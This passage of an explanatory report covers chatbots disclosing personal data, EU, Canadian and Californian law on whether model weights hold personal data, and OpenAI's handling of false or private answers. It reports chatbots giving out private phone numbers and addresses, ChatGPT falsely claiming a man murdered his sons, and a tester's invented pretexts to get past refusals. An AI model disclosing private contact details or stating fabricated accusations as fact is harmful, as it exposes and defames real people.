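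| Claude | Declined | Refused |
| Gemini | Declined | Refused, but gave email addresses he had made public |
| Perplexity | No result reported | Refused, but gave his username on the messaging app Signal |

In these conversations, Grok refused even when Novak falsely said it was a matter of life and death, and it was the only chatbot to point out that he seemed to be asking for his own number. Claude refused after Novak made up a story that the journalist had already given him the number and he had forgotten it.

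xAI may have changed Grok after the December reports, but the comparison cannot establish that. Novak asked about one person, a journalist with a public profile, and mainly wanted a phone number. The Futurism reporters wanted private people's addresses. Either chatbot might also have given a different answer on a second attempt.

ChatGPT's answer seems to conflict with OpenAI's stated aim of declining to give private information even when it is publicly available. Novak thinks the number and address came from a public but obscure PDF of a request for government records that he made to the Federal Trade Commission in 2016. ChatGPT warned that it could not verify whether the number was still current, but this did not address his privacy. When he asked for another number in California, the chatbot gave one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

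Gemini refused to give the phone number but still helped the user by suggesting email addresses that Novak had published for people to use. Perplexity was less consistent, hiding part of his email address but giving out another way to contact him.

Removing the PDF from the web could stop ChatGPT from finding Novak's number again through a search, but it would have no effect on a model that had memorised the number. Novak's account suggests that ChatGPT used a search, but he also describes a general assumption that chatbots give out phone numbers because those numbers were in their training data. He cites an article by Eileen Guo in MIT Technology Review about an Israeli software developer who began to receive customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Gemini may have found the number on a web page, recalled it from its training data or produced it by chance.

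Without the developer's records, outsiders trying to find the cause of a disclosure would have to compare the chatbot's replies with search on and off, for many consenting people. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2026) reports that Yael Eiger and two collaborators are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information. Their work may provide more systematic evidence.

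### From a detail to a name

Novak also gave the chatbots his phone number and asked whose it was. Of the five chatbots, only Gemini correctly named him. He gives that number out freely, so the answer did him no harm. But the same ability could reveal who had called a helpline or placed an anonymous advertisement, and a rule that covers only requests for a named person's details would not cover such lookups.

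Working out who wrote an unsigned text is harder. Novak's number was already public alongside his name, but no page would link an anonymous complaint sent to Tarnmouth council with its author. A chatbot would have to infer the author from the events the text mentions or from similarities to other writing. With web search, it could find a name the model had never memorised by combining facts from several pages that each reveal little. It could also name the wrong person. If the complaint mentioned a job at the council in 1994, the chatbot might pick Tolliver because she is one of the few employees whose names are online.

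## Whether a trained model legally contains personal data

A chatbot's training data and replies can both contain personal data, and EU law regulates them when they do. Regulators and lawyers disagree about whether the model's weights can also contain personal data. Suppose Tarnmouth council downloads an open model that would give Maren Tolliver's phone number in reply to the right prompt. If the weights contain her personal data, the council processes that data by storing the model file, even if nobody ever asks about her. It needs a legal basis to store the file, and her rights of access, correction and erasure apply to it. If the weights contain no personal data, the council's duties cover only personal data in what users type, what a search retrieves and what the chatbot replies.

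The answer also matters when a developer has broken the law in training a model. The EDPB distinguishes three cases in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024):

- **The model retains personal data and its developer runs it.** Regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful.
- **The model retains personal data and another organisation runs it.** Regulators should consider whether that organisation checked how the developer had trained the model, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach.
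- **The developer has made the model anonymous.** The original breach should not affect later use, and the GDPR applies only to any new personal data that people process with the model.

### Hamburg's argument that a model stores no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI), a German state's privacy regulator, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data. Its example is a German sentence meaning "Mia Müller has lied". A tokenizer splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, as in "Mühe", the German word for effort.

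HmbBfDI regards this as a fact about language rather than about a woman called Mia Müller. The EU Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. In the regulator's view, nothing in the weights "relates" to a person in that way, so how well anyone can extract data from the model is irrelevant. The paper notes that Denmark's regulator reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

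The example suits the argument because "ller" after "Mü" is a general pattern, unlike a link between Tolliver's full name and her phone number. The experiments with invented biographies showed that training can store links of this second kind. A single token does not relate to anyone, but neither does a single letter in a phone book, and the phone book still contains personal data. The EDPB also takes the view that information can relate to a person even if its encoding hides the connection, and that software may be able to recover it.

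HmbBfDI also argues that even successful extraction would not make a model's contents personal data. Under the Court's case law, a person is identifiable only if the means of identifying them are lawful and do not take disproportionate time, money or labour. Attacks on models need expertise, and researchers need the training data to tell a memorised detail from an invented one. Even the cheap attack on ChatGPT required specialists and a huge collection of text for comparison. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

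This argument is stronger for obscure people than for well-known ones, because the extraction rates for private contact details were often very low. It also assumes that an attacker needs the same kind of proof as a researcher, but someone looking for Tolliver can check the number by calling it.

Under Hamburg's position, if a council's chatbot makes a false statement about Colin Thorsby, he can still ask the council for access to his personal data in the chatbot's input and output, for its correction and, where the law allows, for its erasure. He cannot demand a change to the model, and a developer's breach in training does not affect whether the council may use the model.

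The regulator may no longer hold this view. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI*, gives a second-hand account, citing two independent sources who said the regulator had explicitly abandoned the view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), has stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

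Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen, argues that public general-purpose models contain personal data. Researchers keep extracting such data from them, so at least some people are likely to be identified, and a chatbot user may need only a prompt beginning "Who is" to do it. She accepts that a model could be anonymous if nobody was reasonably likely to identify anyone from it, and that the risk of identification is much lower in, for example, a messaging app's transcription feature.

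Hamburg claims that nobody can adjust particular facts in the weights without putting the whole model at risk. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), however, cites work in which researchers altered specific facts. The unlearning experiments suggest a position in between, since methods could suppress a fact, but an indirect question could often still recover it.

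### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB for an opinion in September 2024 because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB adopted one that December, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to examine each model.

Some models fail from the start. A model built to imitate one person's voice contains information about that person, and so does any model designed to give personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific individual. For the rest, the EDPB says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects. Such a model is anonymous only if two things are insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

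- the likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, including by statistical methods
- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

Both likelihoods depend on all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Those means depend on the model and its training data, who can access the model, what other information they could obtain, the cost and time involved, and current and future technology. A model that anyone can download must therefore withstand more attempts to obtain personal data than a model that only a firm's employees can use.

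The developer has to supply the evidence. The opinion lists what a regulator may look for, though no item is decisive by itself:

- **Choices before and during training:** which sources the developer excluded, how it filtered or pseudonymised the data, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy.
- **Audits:** code reviews and analysis that check whether the developer carried out the design as planned.
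- **Attack tests:** how often the developer tested the model, how thoroughly, and against which attacks, such as membership inference and attempts to make it repeat training text.
- **Records:** risk assessments, the ratio of training data to parameters, estimates of the chance of identification, and reports of who ran each test and how.

An output filter counts for less than a scrubbed dataset because it may do nothing against someone who has the weights, though it can lower the chance that a query produces Tolliver's number. If a model passes a test, that is evidence only that it resists the attacks in that test. If a regulator cannot confirm from the records that the developer's measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the regulator has not extracted any personal data itself.

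### Why the answer can depend on who holds the model

In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had passed people's comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. The SRB could match the codes to the people. Deloitte had no reasonable means of doing so, according to the law firm Legance (2026).

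The Court accepted that the same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. But the SRB still had to tell people who the recipients of their data would be. The Court assessed this from the SRB's position when it collected the comments, so Deloitte's inability to identify anyone did not affect that duty.

The EDPB draws a further limit from the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). If a holder is reasonably likely to pass information to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the information is personal data for the recipient and indirectly for the original holder too. The EDPB adds that a company processing data on another's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from the other's perspective. A cloud provider that stores weights for a developer therefore could not call them anonymous merely because its own staff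 cannot extract anything.

The ruling applies only imperfectly to language models. Deloitte lacked the key that connected a code to a person, but someone who gets "Maren Tolliver, 555 0142" out of a model needs no key, because the output names her. Holders of a model differ mainly in how easily they can get such an output. The law firm VISCHER (2024) had already proposed treating the prompt as the key. In its view, a model contains only the few personal details it has memorised, in pseudonymised form, and whether anyone is reasonably likely to use the right prompt depends on the application.

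Suppose a developer licenses its model to a firm that can use it only through a program that accepts only requests to sort invoices and gives nobody access to the weights. The firm can fairly argue that the model is anonymous in its hands. The developer can't fairly argue the same for itself, because it has the training data and engineers who can run any prompt. If the developer also publishes the weights, anyone can try to extract information from them, so the abilities of the most capable users become relevant to whether the model is anonymous in the developer's hands.

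### The three criteria in the draft guidelines

The EDPB adopted the anonymisation guidelines on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, and no final version appears to have followed. They update a 2014 opinion by its predecessor, which the EDPB had relied on in its opinion on AI models. Information that meets all three criteria is anonymous:

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of details that relates to a single person.
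- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record with information about the same person from another source.
- **No inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data.

Failing a criterion does not settle the matter, but it requires further analysis of whether someone could single out a person.

Language models usually have no rows or records to isolate or link, so the inference criterion matters most for them. The EDPB mentions AI models directly in discussing this criterion. A model fails it if someone can prompt the model with what they already know about a person and obtain new information that is specific and meaningful.

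An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must be liable to affect the person's rights or interests, rely on the data under examination, and not be obtainable from general knowledge or information about the population at large. In the EDPB's example, "green is a popular colour" allows a guess that Connor likes green, but that does not make the statement personal data about Connor.

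The same distinction separates memorising Tolliver's email address from guessing it. To test which has happened, the EDPB suggests comparing the original model with one trained in the same way on the same data, minus anything about Tolliver. If the address is as easy to obtain from the second model as from the original, the inference does not come from her data. If the address can be obtained only from the original model, that model holds information about her.

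Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison, but a developer cannot retrain a large model for each person in its dataset. The developer can approximate the comparison with less computation by testing the model on people who were absent from the training data, as Luo and colleagues did with mGPT.

A technique counts if it succeeds against even one person, unless nobody can distinguish the correct results from errors. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of a large organisation's employees, but only one result is reliable and there is no way to tell which. This does not breach the inference criterion. A list of email addresses from mGPT also had few correct results, with about one in 350 real, but an email address is much easier to check than a salary, since anyone can write to it.

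Several of the EDPB's other points count against Hamburg's claim that extraction takes disproportionate or unlawful effort:

- Most documented techniques for identifying people need few resources and run on ordinary hardware, and AI agents are likely to make them cheaper still.
- A developer should be cautious about assuming that nobody would want to identify the people in its data.
- A legal ban on extraction normally counts as a barrier, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will ignore it.
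- A ban in a contract, which would include a chatbot's terms of service, is not equivalent to a legal ban.

Identification can also become more likely over time, and anonymous information then becomes personal data again. A council that keeps an old model on its server could acquire legal duties if someone else publishes a better attack.

### The proposed change to the definition of personal data

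On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Millendorf, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, explains that it would have added three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the new wording, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information also would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

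That last provision would have mattered most for AI models. Under the EDPB's reading of the SRB ruling, a company that passes on a model has to consider what its recipients can do. Under the proposal, a company that had downloaded a model but couldn't extract personal data from it might have been able to pass it on to people who could, without treating the model as personal data. The original developer would have gained less, because it has the means to identify people.

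In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, announced a joint opinion in *Digital Omnibus*. They "strongly urge" lawmakers to reject the new definition, which they say goes beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also oppose letting the Commission decide, through its own measure, when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because that would determine where the law applies.

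Most of the member states' governments evidently agreed. A draft dated 20 February and a compromise text of 21 May both removed the new definition, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position then, and final negotiations cannot start until it does. The existing definition, as the Court interprets it, therefore still applies, although the negotiators could in principle restore the Commission's wording.

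### California's answer and the database argument

In 2024, California passed Assembly Bill 1008, effective January 2025, which amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. The act now provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information.

The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, dismisses the Hamburg thesis in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, saying it is "fascinating that anyone would contend that private data is not being stored".

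California's wording is broader than the EDPB's test in one respect, because it refers to what a system is capable of and sets no threshold for how likely the output must be. But it names AI systems, so a company could argue that it does not cover a file of weights with no software around it. The act also excludes much publicly available information, including what government bodies lawfully publish. If a California town printed its clerk's phone number in its minutes, a model that had memorised the number from there would probably hold no personal information under the act, although the number would still be personal data under the GDPR.

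The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group, opposes treating models as containing personal data. In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, Stout (2026) argues that weights encode probabilities across language and contain no retrievable records. On this view, a statement such as "John Doe is a lawyer in Chicago" may combine a common name, a common job and a large city, so treating it as a leak would be a mistake. American privacy law generally imposes liability for disclosing, misusing or failing to protect information, so Stout would regulate a model's outputs, not its weights.

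Much of this is compatible with the evidence. The cue experiments support the claim that a correct detail can come from a guess, and Stout acknowledges that a model can harm someone's privacy without repeating training text exactly. The argument from rarity is weaker. Stout gives an extraction rate of about 0.1 per cent for GPT-2, based on 604 memorised passages in 600,000 outputs. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, so nobody knows how many of the others were memorised. Even an accurate rate would matter more to a lawmaker weighing harms and benefits than to a regulator applying the EDPB's test, under which one person is enough.

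A store of information can contain personal data without working like a database. A box of unsorted letters can contain names even though it has no query function and finding a particular name may take days. It is more useful to ask whether someone could extract the name with reasonable effort.

### A model that reveals 1 per cent of email addresses

In tests on mGPT3-13B, researchers recovered about 1 per cent of the email addresses they tried, mostly with prompts that contained much of the answer. They always took the model's most likely output, so repeating a prompt would give the same result. The figure is therefore the share of addresses that the model gives every time, not each person's chance of exposure. Even a share this small is significant, because the EDPB's test concerns the people behind those addresses.

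Many of these successes are guesses. Suppose the training data hold the addresses of a million people, and the model gets 1 per cent of them right, but also gets 0.9 per cent right for people it has never encountered. Guessing then accounts for 9,000 of the 10,000 correct addresses, leaving about 1,000 that it doesn't explain. For mGPT, the difference between the two rates was too small to give a reliable number, but at least one recovered address had nothing in common with the prompt. One such address is enough to fail the test if the model memorised it and someone is reasonably likely to obtain it.

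That last condition gives the developer its best defence. The successful prompts came from pages that already show the address, and prompts with little more than a name rarely worked. The defence is weaker if the page is no longer online, or if someone has a copy with the contact details blacked out.

Further testing may not help the developer much. If it tests 1,000 randomly chosen people and recovers nothing, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or 30,000 people in ten million. A clean result from a sample therefore cannot show that the risk is insignificant for every person. The developer would also need evidence from how it trained the model, such as the use of strong differential privacy.

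The table applies each position to this model.

| Position | Does the model hold personal data? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg (2024) | No | Tokens and weights do not relate to a person, and extraction takes disproportionate effort |
| EDPB, Opinion 28/2024 | Probably, unless the developer can prove otherwise | Whether the risk is insignificant for every person in the training data |
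| EDPB, draft Guidelines 02/2026 | Yes, if someone can obtain at least one address that depends on that person's data | Whether the address could have been guessed without it |
| EDPS v SRB | Possibly for some holders and not others | What each holder, and anyone likely to receive the model, can extract |
| VISCHER | Only the memorised addresses, and only in some uses | Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use the right prompt |
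| California, AB 1008 | Yes, if the system can output an address that is not publicly available | What the system is capable of |
| Stout | No | Only outputs can violate privacy |

For a general-purpose chatbot, answers about public figures may be more decisive evidence than email addresses. The GDPR protects public figures as well as private people, and a model that can name a living head of state without a web search is disclosing personal data from its training. This takes only an ordinary question, without an attack or a copy of the original page. OpenAI tests its models on facts about people and wants them to answer questions about public figures, so a regulator could argue that they are designed to provide personal data, which would rule out anonymity. If the EDPB's test is read literally, almost no useful chatbot model could pass it, however well the model protected private people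 like Maren Tolliver.

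## What privacy law requires when a chatbot talks about a named person

Privacy law applies to what a chatbot says about real people, whether or not the model's weights contain personal data, but none of the laws, guidelines or decisions covered here completely bans chatbots from naming people. They deal with how the developer obtained the information, how accurate and sensitive it is, and what the person can do about it. A reply that correctly names Maren Tolliver as a former town clerk is therefore much easier to defend than one that gives her home address or wrongly names Colin Thorsby.

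### The Canadian findings on ChatGPT

On 6 May 2026, Canada's federal privacy regulator and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the results of a three-year investigation. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The regulators questioned OpenAI staff and tested both models.

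The privacy regulators who jointly investigated OpenAI accepted that building a chatbot was a legitimate purpose, but found that the company had collected far more personal information than it needed. More than 99 per cent of the pretraining data came from crawling publicly accessible websites, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Those sites included social media and discussion forums, where people talk about their health and politics and spread rumours about others.

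Canadian privacy law relies mainly on consent. Under the federal law, an organisation can sometimes treat consent as implied, but it generally needs express consent if the information is sensitive or the person would not expect the use. It does not need consent for "publicly available" information, but the law defines that term narrowly, and a web page that anyone can read may not qualify.

The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators applied these rules to ChatGPT's answers as well as its training. They found that people who are not public figures would not have expected ChatGPT to disclose information about them, so OpenAI should have obtained their express consent. This came close to banning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from discussing such people, because OpenAI had no practical way to ask them all for consent.

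OpenAI replied that it had trained the models to withhold private details. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3.5 did so 98 per cent of the time and GPT-4 100 per cent, but the company gave the regulators no evidence for those figures. The tests also covered only some of the information the law protects. For example, OpenAI had no measure of whether ChatGPT would disclose opinions or rumours about someone.

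#### Accuracy of answers about people

OpenAI had not assessed the general accuracy of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers about people. Its only tests of accuracy about individuals concerned false claims that someone had committed a crime. It had also tested the models on nine other subjects, including history, science and code. GPT-4 was right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 averaged 19 percentage points lower. When the regulators asked for figures on personal information, OpenAI pointed to an outside study that found a hallucination rate of 3 per cent, but that study measured how well models summarise a document.

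The federal law requires personal information to be as accurate as necessary for its purpose, so the accuracy required depends on how that purpose is described. OpenAI described it as developing models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. Under that description, a fluent but false biography might be good enough. The regulators looked instead at what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT. They reasoned that an error could do serious harm in the assessment of a housing application, though it may matter little in a wedding speech.

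They objected that users could not tell how far to trust an answer, though they did not demand perfect accuracy. ChatGPT's permanent warning about mistakes was in small grey type at the bottom of the screen, and GPT-3.5 gave no sources. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly said that an academic had worked on a research project, then confirmed the claim when the tester asked.

A chatbot's false answer about someone can be unlawful in one Canadian province and lawful in another. Quebec's accuracy rule applies when an organisation uses information to make a decision about someone, and the province's regulator found no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information in that way. British Columbia's rule covers those decisions and also disclosures to other organisations. Both rules might leave out a false biography that a neighbour reads out of curiosity.

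#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. It told the regulators that it had trained the models that replaced them on data in which a new tool masks private people's names and contact details, although OpenAI keeps the unmasked originals. It also added web search with links to sources and began publishing test results on questions about people.

On PersonQA, the models' accuracy ranged from 15.5 to 70 per cent, with an average of 41 per cent, which the regulators called relatively low. The remaining 59 per cent probably includes abstentions as well as errors. A newer test asks for biographies of notable people, but not of private individuals. GPT-5-Thinking's hallucination rate on that test was 3.7 per cent without web browsing and 1 per cent with it. If those rates are per claim and errors are independent, a biography with 30 claims would contain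 at least one error about 68 per cent of the time without browsing and 26 per cent with it.

The four regulators disagreed about whether the changes were enough.

| Regulator | Consent | Accuracy | Access, correction and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Breach, unresolved for scraped data | Breach in some uses | Breach |
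| Alberta | Breach, unresolved for scraped data | Breach | Breach |
| Quebec | Breach, unresolved | No finding | Breach, conditionally resolved |

The federal regulator accepted implied consent for future models, reasoning that masking had reduced the risk and that people now have a better idea of how companies train AI. British Columbia and Alberta concluded that OpenAI has not obtained, and cannot obtain, the consent their laws require for scraped data. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the law professor Scassa points out that the OpenAI case exposed differences in wording between the three laws, which officially count as "substantially similar".

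The regulators' cautious verdict, "conditionally resolved", rests largely on OpenAI's own account. They considered the new measures but did not test the later models. They had recommended that OpenAI stop collecting data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media, and link to the source of personal information in answers wherever possible. OpenAI's seven further commitments include neither step, though it did agree to send quarterly progress reports. OpenAI disputes the findings and says it complied with the law in most respects. The federal regulator can only make recommendations, but the provincial ones can also issue orders.

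In one of the seven commitments, OpenAI agreed to test a safeguard that would make its models refuse to give the name or birth date of a public figure's child or other minor relative, even if it appears on a current web page. The safeguard would not apply to minors who are public figures themselves.

### The draft European guidelines on scraping

In the EU, a developer can process personal data without consent if it has another legal basis. The European Data Protection Board expects consent to be impractical for web scraping, because the developer has no direct contact with the people whose data it collects. The Board's draft Guidelines 03/2026 therefore focus on "legitimate interests", the basis that private developers usually claim. To rely on this basis, the developer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests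 of the people concerned do not outweigh that interest.

The last condition depends partly on who published the information. People are more likely to expect others to reuse what they have made public themselves. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer trains a text model only on freely accessible material that people have clearly chosen to publish. The developer also limits memorisation, restricts harmful output, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. The EDPB thinks this would generally pass. Tolliver's case is less clear, because the council published the minutes that name her, and she may not have had a choice.

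A developer whose interests would otherwise be outweighed can add safeguards to change the balance. The EDPB suggests deduplicating data to limit memorisation, offering an opt-out list that people can join before scraping starts, and excluding online directories where anyone can look up a person's address. These are examples, and each developer has to work out which measures suit its model.

Stricter rules apply to data about health, political opinions, sexual orientation and similar matters, which the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing. The EDPB accepts that a scraper may collect some by accident. It draws on a 2019 EU court ruling that limited a search engine's duties to its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer that wants to use this reasoning must, at a minimum:

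- filter out such data, and sites that typically contain it, before collection
- delete any that it finds afterwards, including when someone makes a plausible request
- test the model's resistance to extraction and filter its output
- monitor replies after release and act when sensitive data appears

An answer that names a politician's party may reveal a political opinion, so these rules could affect even ordinary questions about public life. The draft does not require a chatbot to refuse all such questions. GDPR exceptions can apply, including one for information that the person has clearly made public.

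#### Accuracy and deletion

The European Data Protection Board recommends that developers meet the accuracy principle, which also covers a model's output, by using official and well-maintained sources, recording when they collected each page and checking random samples for errors. These steps would help if a council's website had named the wrong clerk, but they would do much less to prevent a model from inventing an answer.

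Deleting data from a trained model is harder, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) relies on output filters when sensitive data appears in replies. Critics object that a filter hides data without removing it. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter, and a reworded answer may get past the filter.

This objection is stronger if a model's weights contain personal data, because filtering only the replies would then leave a request for erasure partly unmet. Otherwise, an effective filter may be enough. The EDPB says unlearning may become an alternative to filters if it can guarantee deletion, which current methods do not.

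Canadian regulators recommended that OpenAI either "untrain" its models or show why it could not. OpenAI answered that each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so it cannot isolate one person's influence on the weights afterwards. The federal regulator accepted blocking, together with OpenAI's other measures, as an adequate substitute.

### A false murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, who has never faced a criminal charge. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), he asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. It added that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison and that the case had shocked the country.

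None of this had happened, but some of the background was right. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. These details could have come from training data or from lucky guesses, since a Norwegian name makes a Norwegian city likely. Either way, a neighbour who recognised them would have had more reason to believe the rest.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what he regarded as a template answer. On 20 March 2025, noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, took his case to the Norwegian regulator. (Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR.) It asked the regulator to do three things:

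- order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen
- restrict the processing of his data during the investigation
- consider a fine

The request for fine-tuning reflects the critics' objection to filters, because fine-tuning would change the model as well as its visible replies. Since Holmen has no public role, a reply that the model has no information about him would also correct the inaccuracy, so OpenAI would not have to teach it the facts of his life.

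#### Are invented statements personal data?

One could argue that an invented story is not information about anyone, because the model strings together likely words and no record of a crime by Holmen exists for OpenAI to correct. This argument is most persuasive when a chatbot invents a character who happens to share a real person's name. If a user asks for a detective story and the villain is called Colin Thorsby, few readers would take it as a claim about the Colin Thorsby who lives in Tarnmouth.

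Holmen's case is different because he asked about a real person by his full name, and ChatGPT presented its answer as fact. The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make little sense if false statements could not be personal data. The Canadian regulators interpreted their own laws similarly, counting fabricated details about people as personal information that ChatGPT can generate. Even Stout, who argues that model weights contain no personal data, would regulate models' outputs.

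Even if the story is personal data, its plain inaccuracy may not be enough to prove a breach. The GDPR requires a company to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, taking into account why the data is processed. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement published with its complaint, noyb accuses OpenAI of knowingly allowing defamatory results. In the complaint, noyb also quotes OpenAI's warning that output may not always be accurate, and treats it as an admission that the model cannot comply.

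The warning alone doesn't support that inference, because a company can admit that errors will occur and still have taken reasonable steps against them. The Canadian regulators even wanted OpenAI to make its warnings more prominent. But a general warning does little for Holmen, who is harmed if other people believe the story. A regulator would need to know what OpenAI had done to prevent false criminal claims, a problem it had already identified, and how it responded when he complained.

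OpenAI has since added web search to ChatGPT. noyb concedes that this may make the same answer less likely, but the original conversation still exists.

### Asking OpenAI to remove an answer about a common name

Anyone can ask OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving out information about them, even if they don't have an account. The procedure is harder for people with common names. In an invented example, ChatGPT tells a patient that Emma Jones, a physiotherapist in Tarnmouth, lost her licence for falsifying records, although she has never lost it.

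#### Evidence and identity

Jones uses OpenAI's privacy portal to ask for personal data to be removed from ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI asks for the details that appear, links to the chats, precise reasons for removal, proof of identity and a contact address. The chat belongs to the patient, so Jones must either get the link from the patient or get ChatGPT to repeat the accusation. If ChatGPT makes the accusation in one reply out of 50, Jones has about an 82 per cent chance of not seeing it in ten attempts.

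OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it also checks whether the model produces the disputed information. The same randomness could affect that check, so the original link is valuable.

Emma Jones's passport proves her name, but it does not prove that ChatGPT's reply is about her. The reply also includes her town and profession, so a letter from her professional register could settle whether it is about her. If the reply had contained only the claim that "Emma Jones" falsified records, it might be impossible to tell which Emma Jones it was about, if any.

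OpenAI does not correct or block information that it cannot connect to the person making the request. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts identified this as a gap, and OpenAI gave them no figures on how many requests fail for this reason. The federal office also noted that information OpenAI cannot link to one individual may not legally be that individual's personal information. That makes sense for a stray name in a training file, but a patient who reads an accusation against Emma Jones may still assume it concerns the only Emma Jones they know.

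European law has a similar limit. If a company does not need to identify the people in its data, it does not have to collect more information just to answer their requests. The rights of access, correction and erasure then apply only if the person supplies enough detail to be identified. Jones therefore improves her chances by giving OpenAI more personal information.

#### Balancing her privacy against the public interest

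Several of the criteria OpenAI uses at this stage conflict in Jones's case. She is a private individual, but the accusation concerns her work, and OpenAI gives weight to information that helps users assess professional services. An allegation of misconduct can do great damage, but the public may have a good reason to know about a real one.

The decisive point is probably that the accusation is false, and the letter from the register would be strong evidence of that. If she really had lost her licence 15 years ago and later regained it, the outcome would be much less certain. OpenAI would consider the age of the case, whether the answer mentioned that she had regained her licence, and whether patients still had an interest in knowing.

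A politician or celebrity would find it harder to get information deleted. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it identifies public figures by their presence on the internet, which generally means having a Wikipedia page. It tends to refuse to delete information that forms part of their public image. The regulators did not obtain enough evidence to judge whether this process works well.

#### What happens if OpenAI agrees

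OpenAI has several ways to act on a successful request, and they differ in how much they remove.

| Measure | Effect on the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model | May correct the false statement | Does not always work |
| Prompt the model to search the web | Draws on current pages about the person | Depends on finding the right Emma Jones |
| Block a specific detail | Leaves other facts available | OpenAI described this option for public figures |
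| Block the person's name | Stops answers that contain it | Also removes true statements and can affect namesakes |

For the last measure, OpenAI adds the name to a blocklist. One filter checks what users type for the name, and another checks what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI also uses the list to remove the name from future training data.

OpenAI has to keep a name in order to suppress it. If the company deleted every record of "Emma Jones", its software could not recognise those words in the next reply or the next batch of web pages. Storing the name as a code would hide it from someone who glanced at the list, but the software would still have to match it. The EDPB's proposed opt-out lists would also have to keep identifying details, because people join them by supplying those details. A request for erasure can therefore create a small new record showing that the person asked for something to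 be erased.

Blocking "Emma Jones" everywhere would affect everyone who shares the name, as the errors over "David Mayer" showed in 2024. OpenAI says it takes shared names into account. It could, for instance, block the name only when "Tarnmouth" appears nearby. That would spare most people who share the name, but it would miss a reply about "Emma Jones, the physiotherapist by the harbour". If the name were removed from training data instead, the next model could lose accurate information about other people called Emma Jones, who would have no reason to suspect that someone else's request was the cause.

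Even a successful request applies only to ChatGPT, so Jones would have to approach each search engine and original website separately.

#### A real request

In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. They were dissatisfied with the response and complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes how the complaint was settled.

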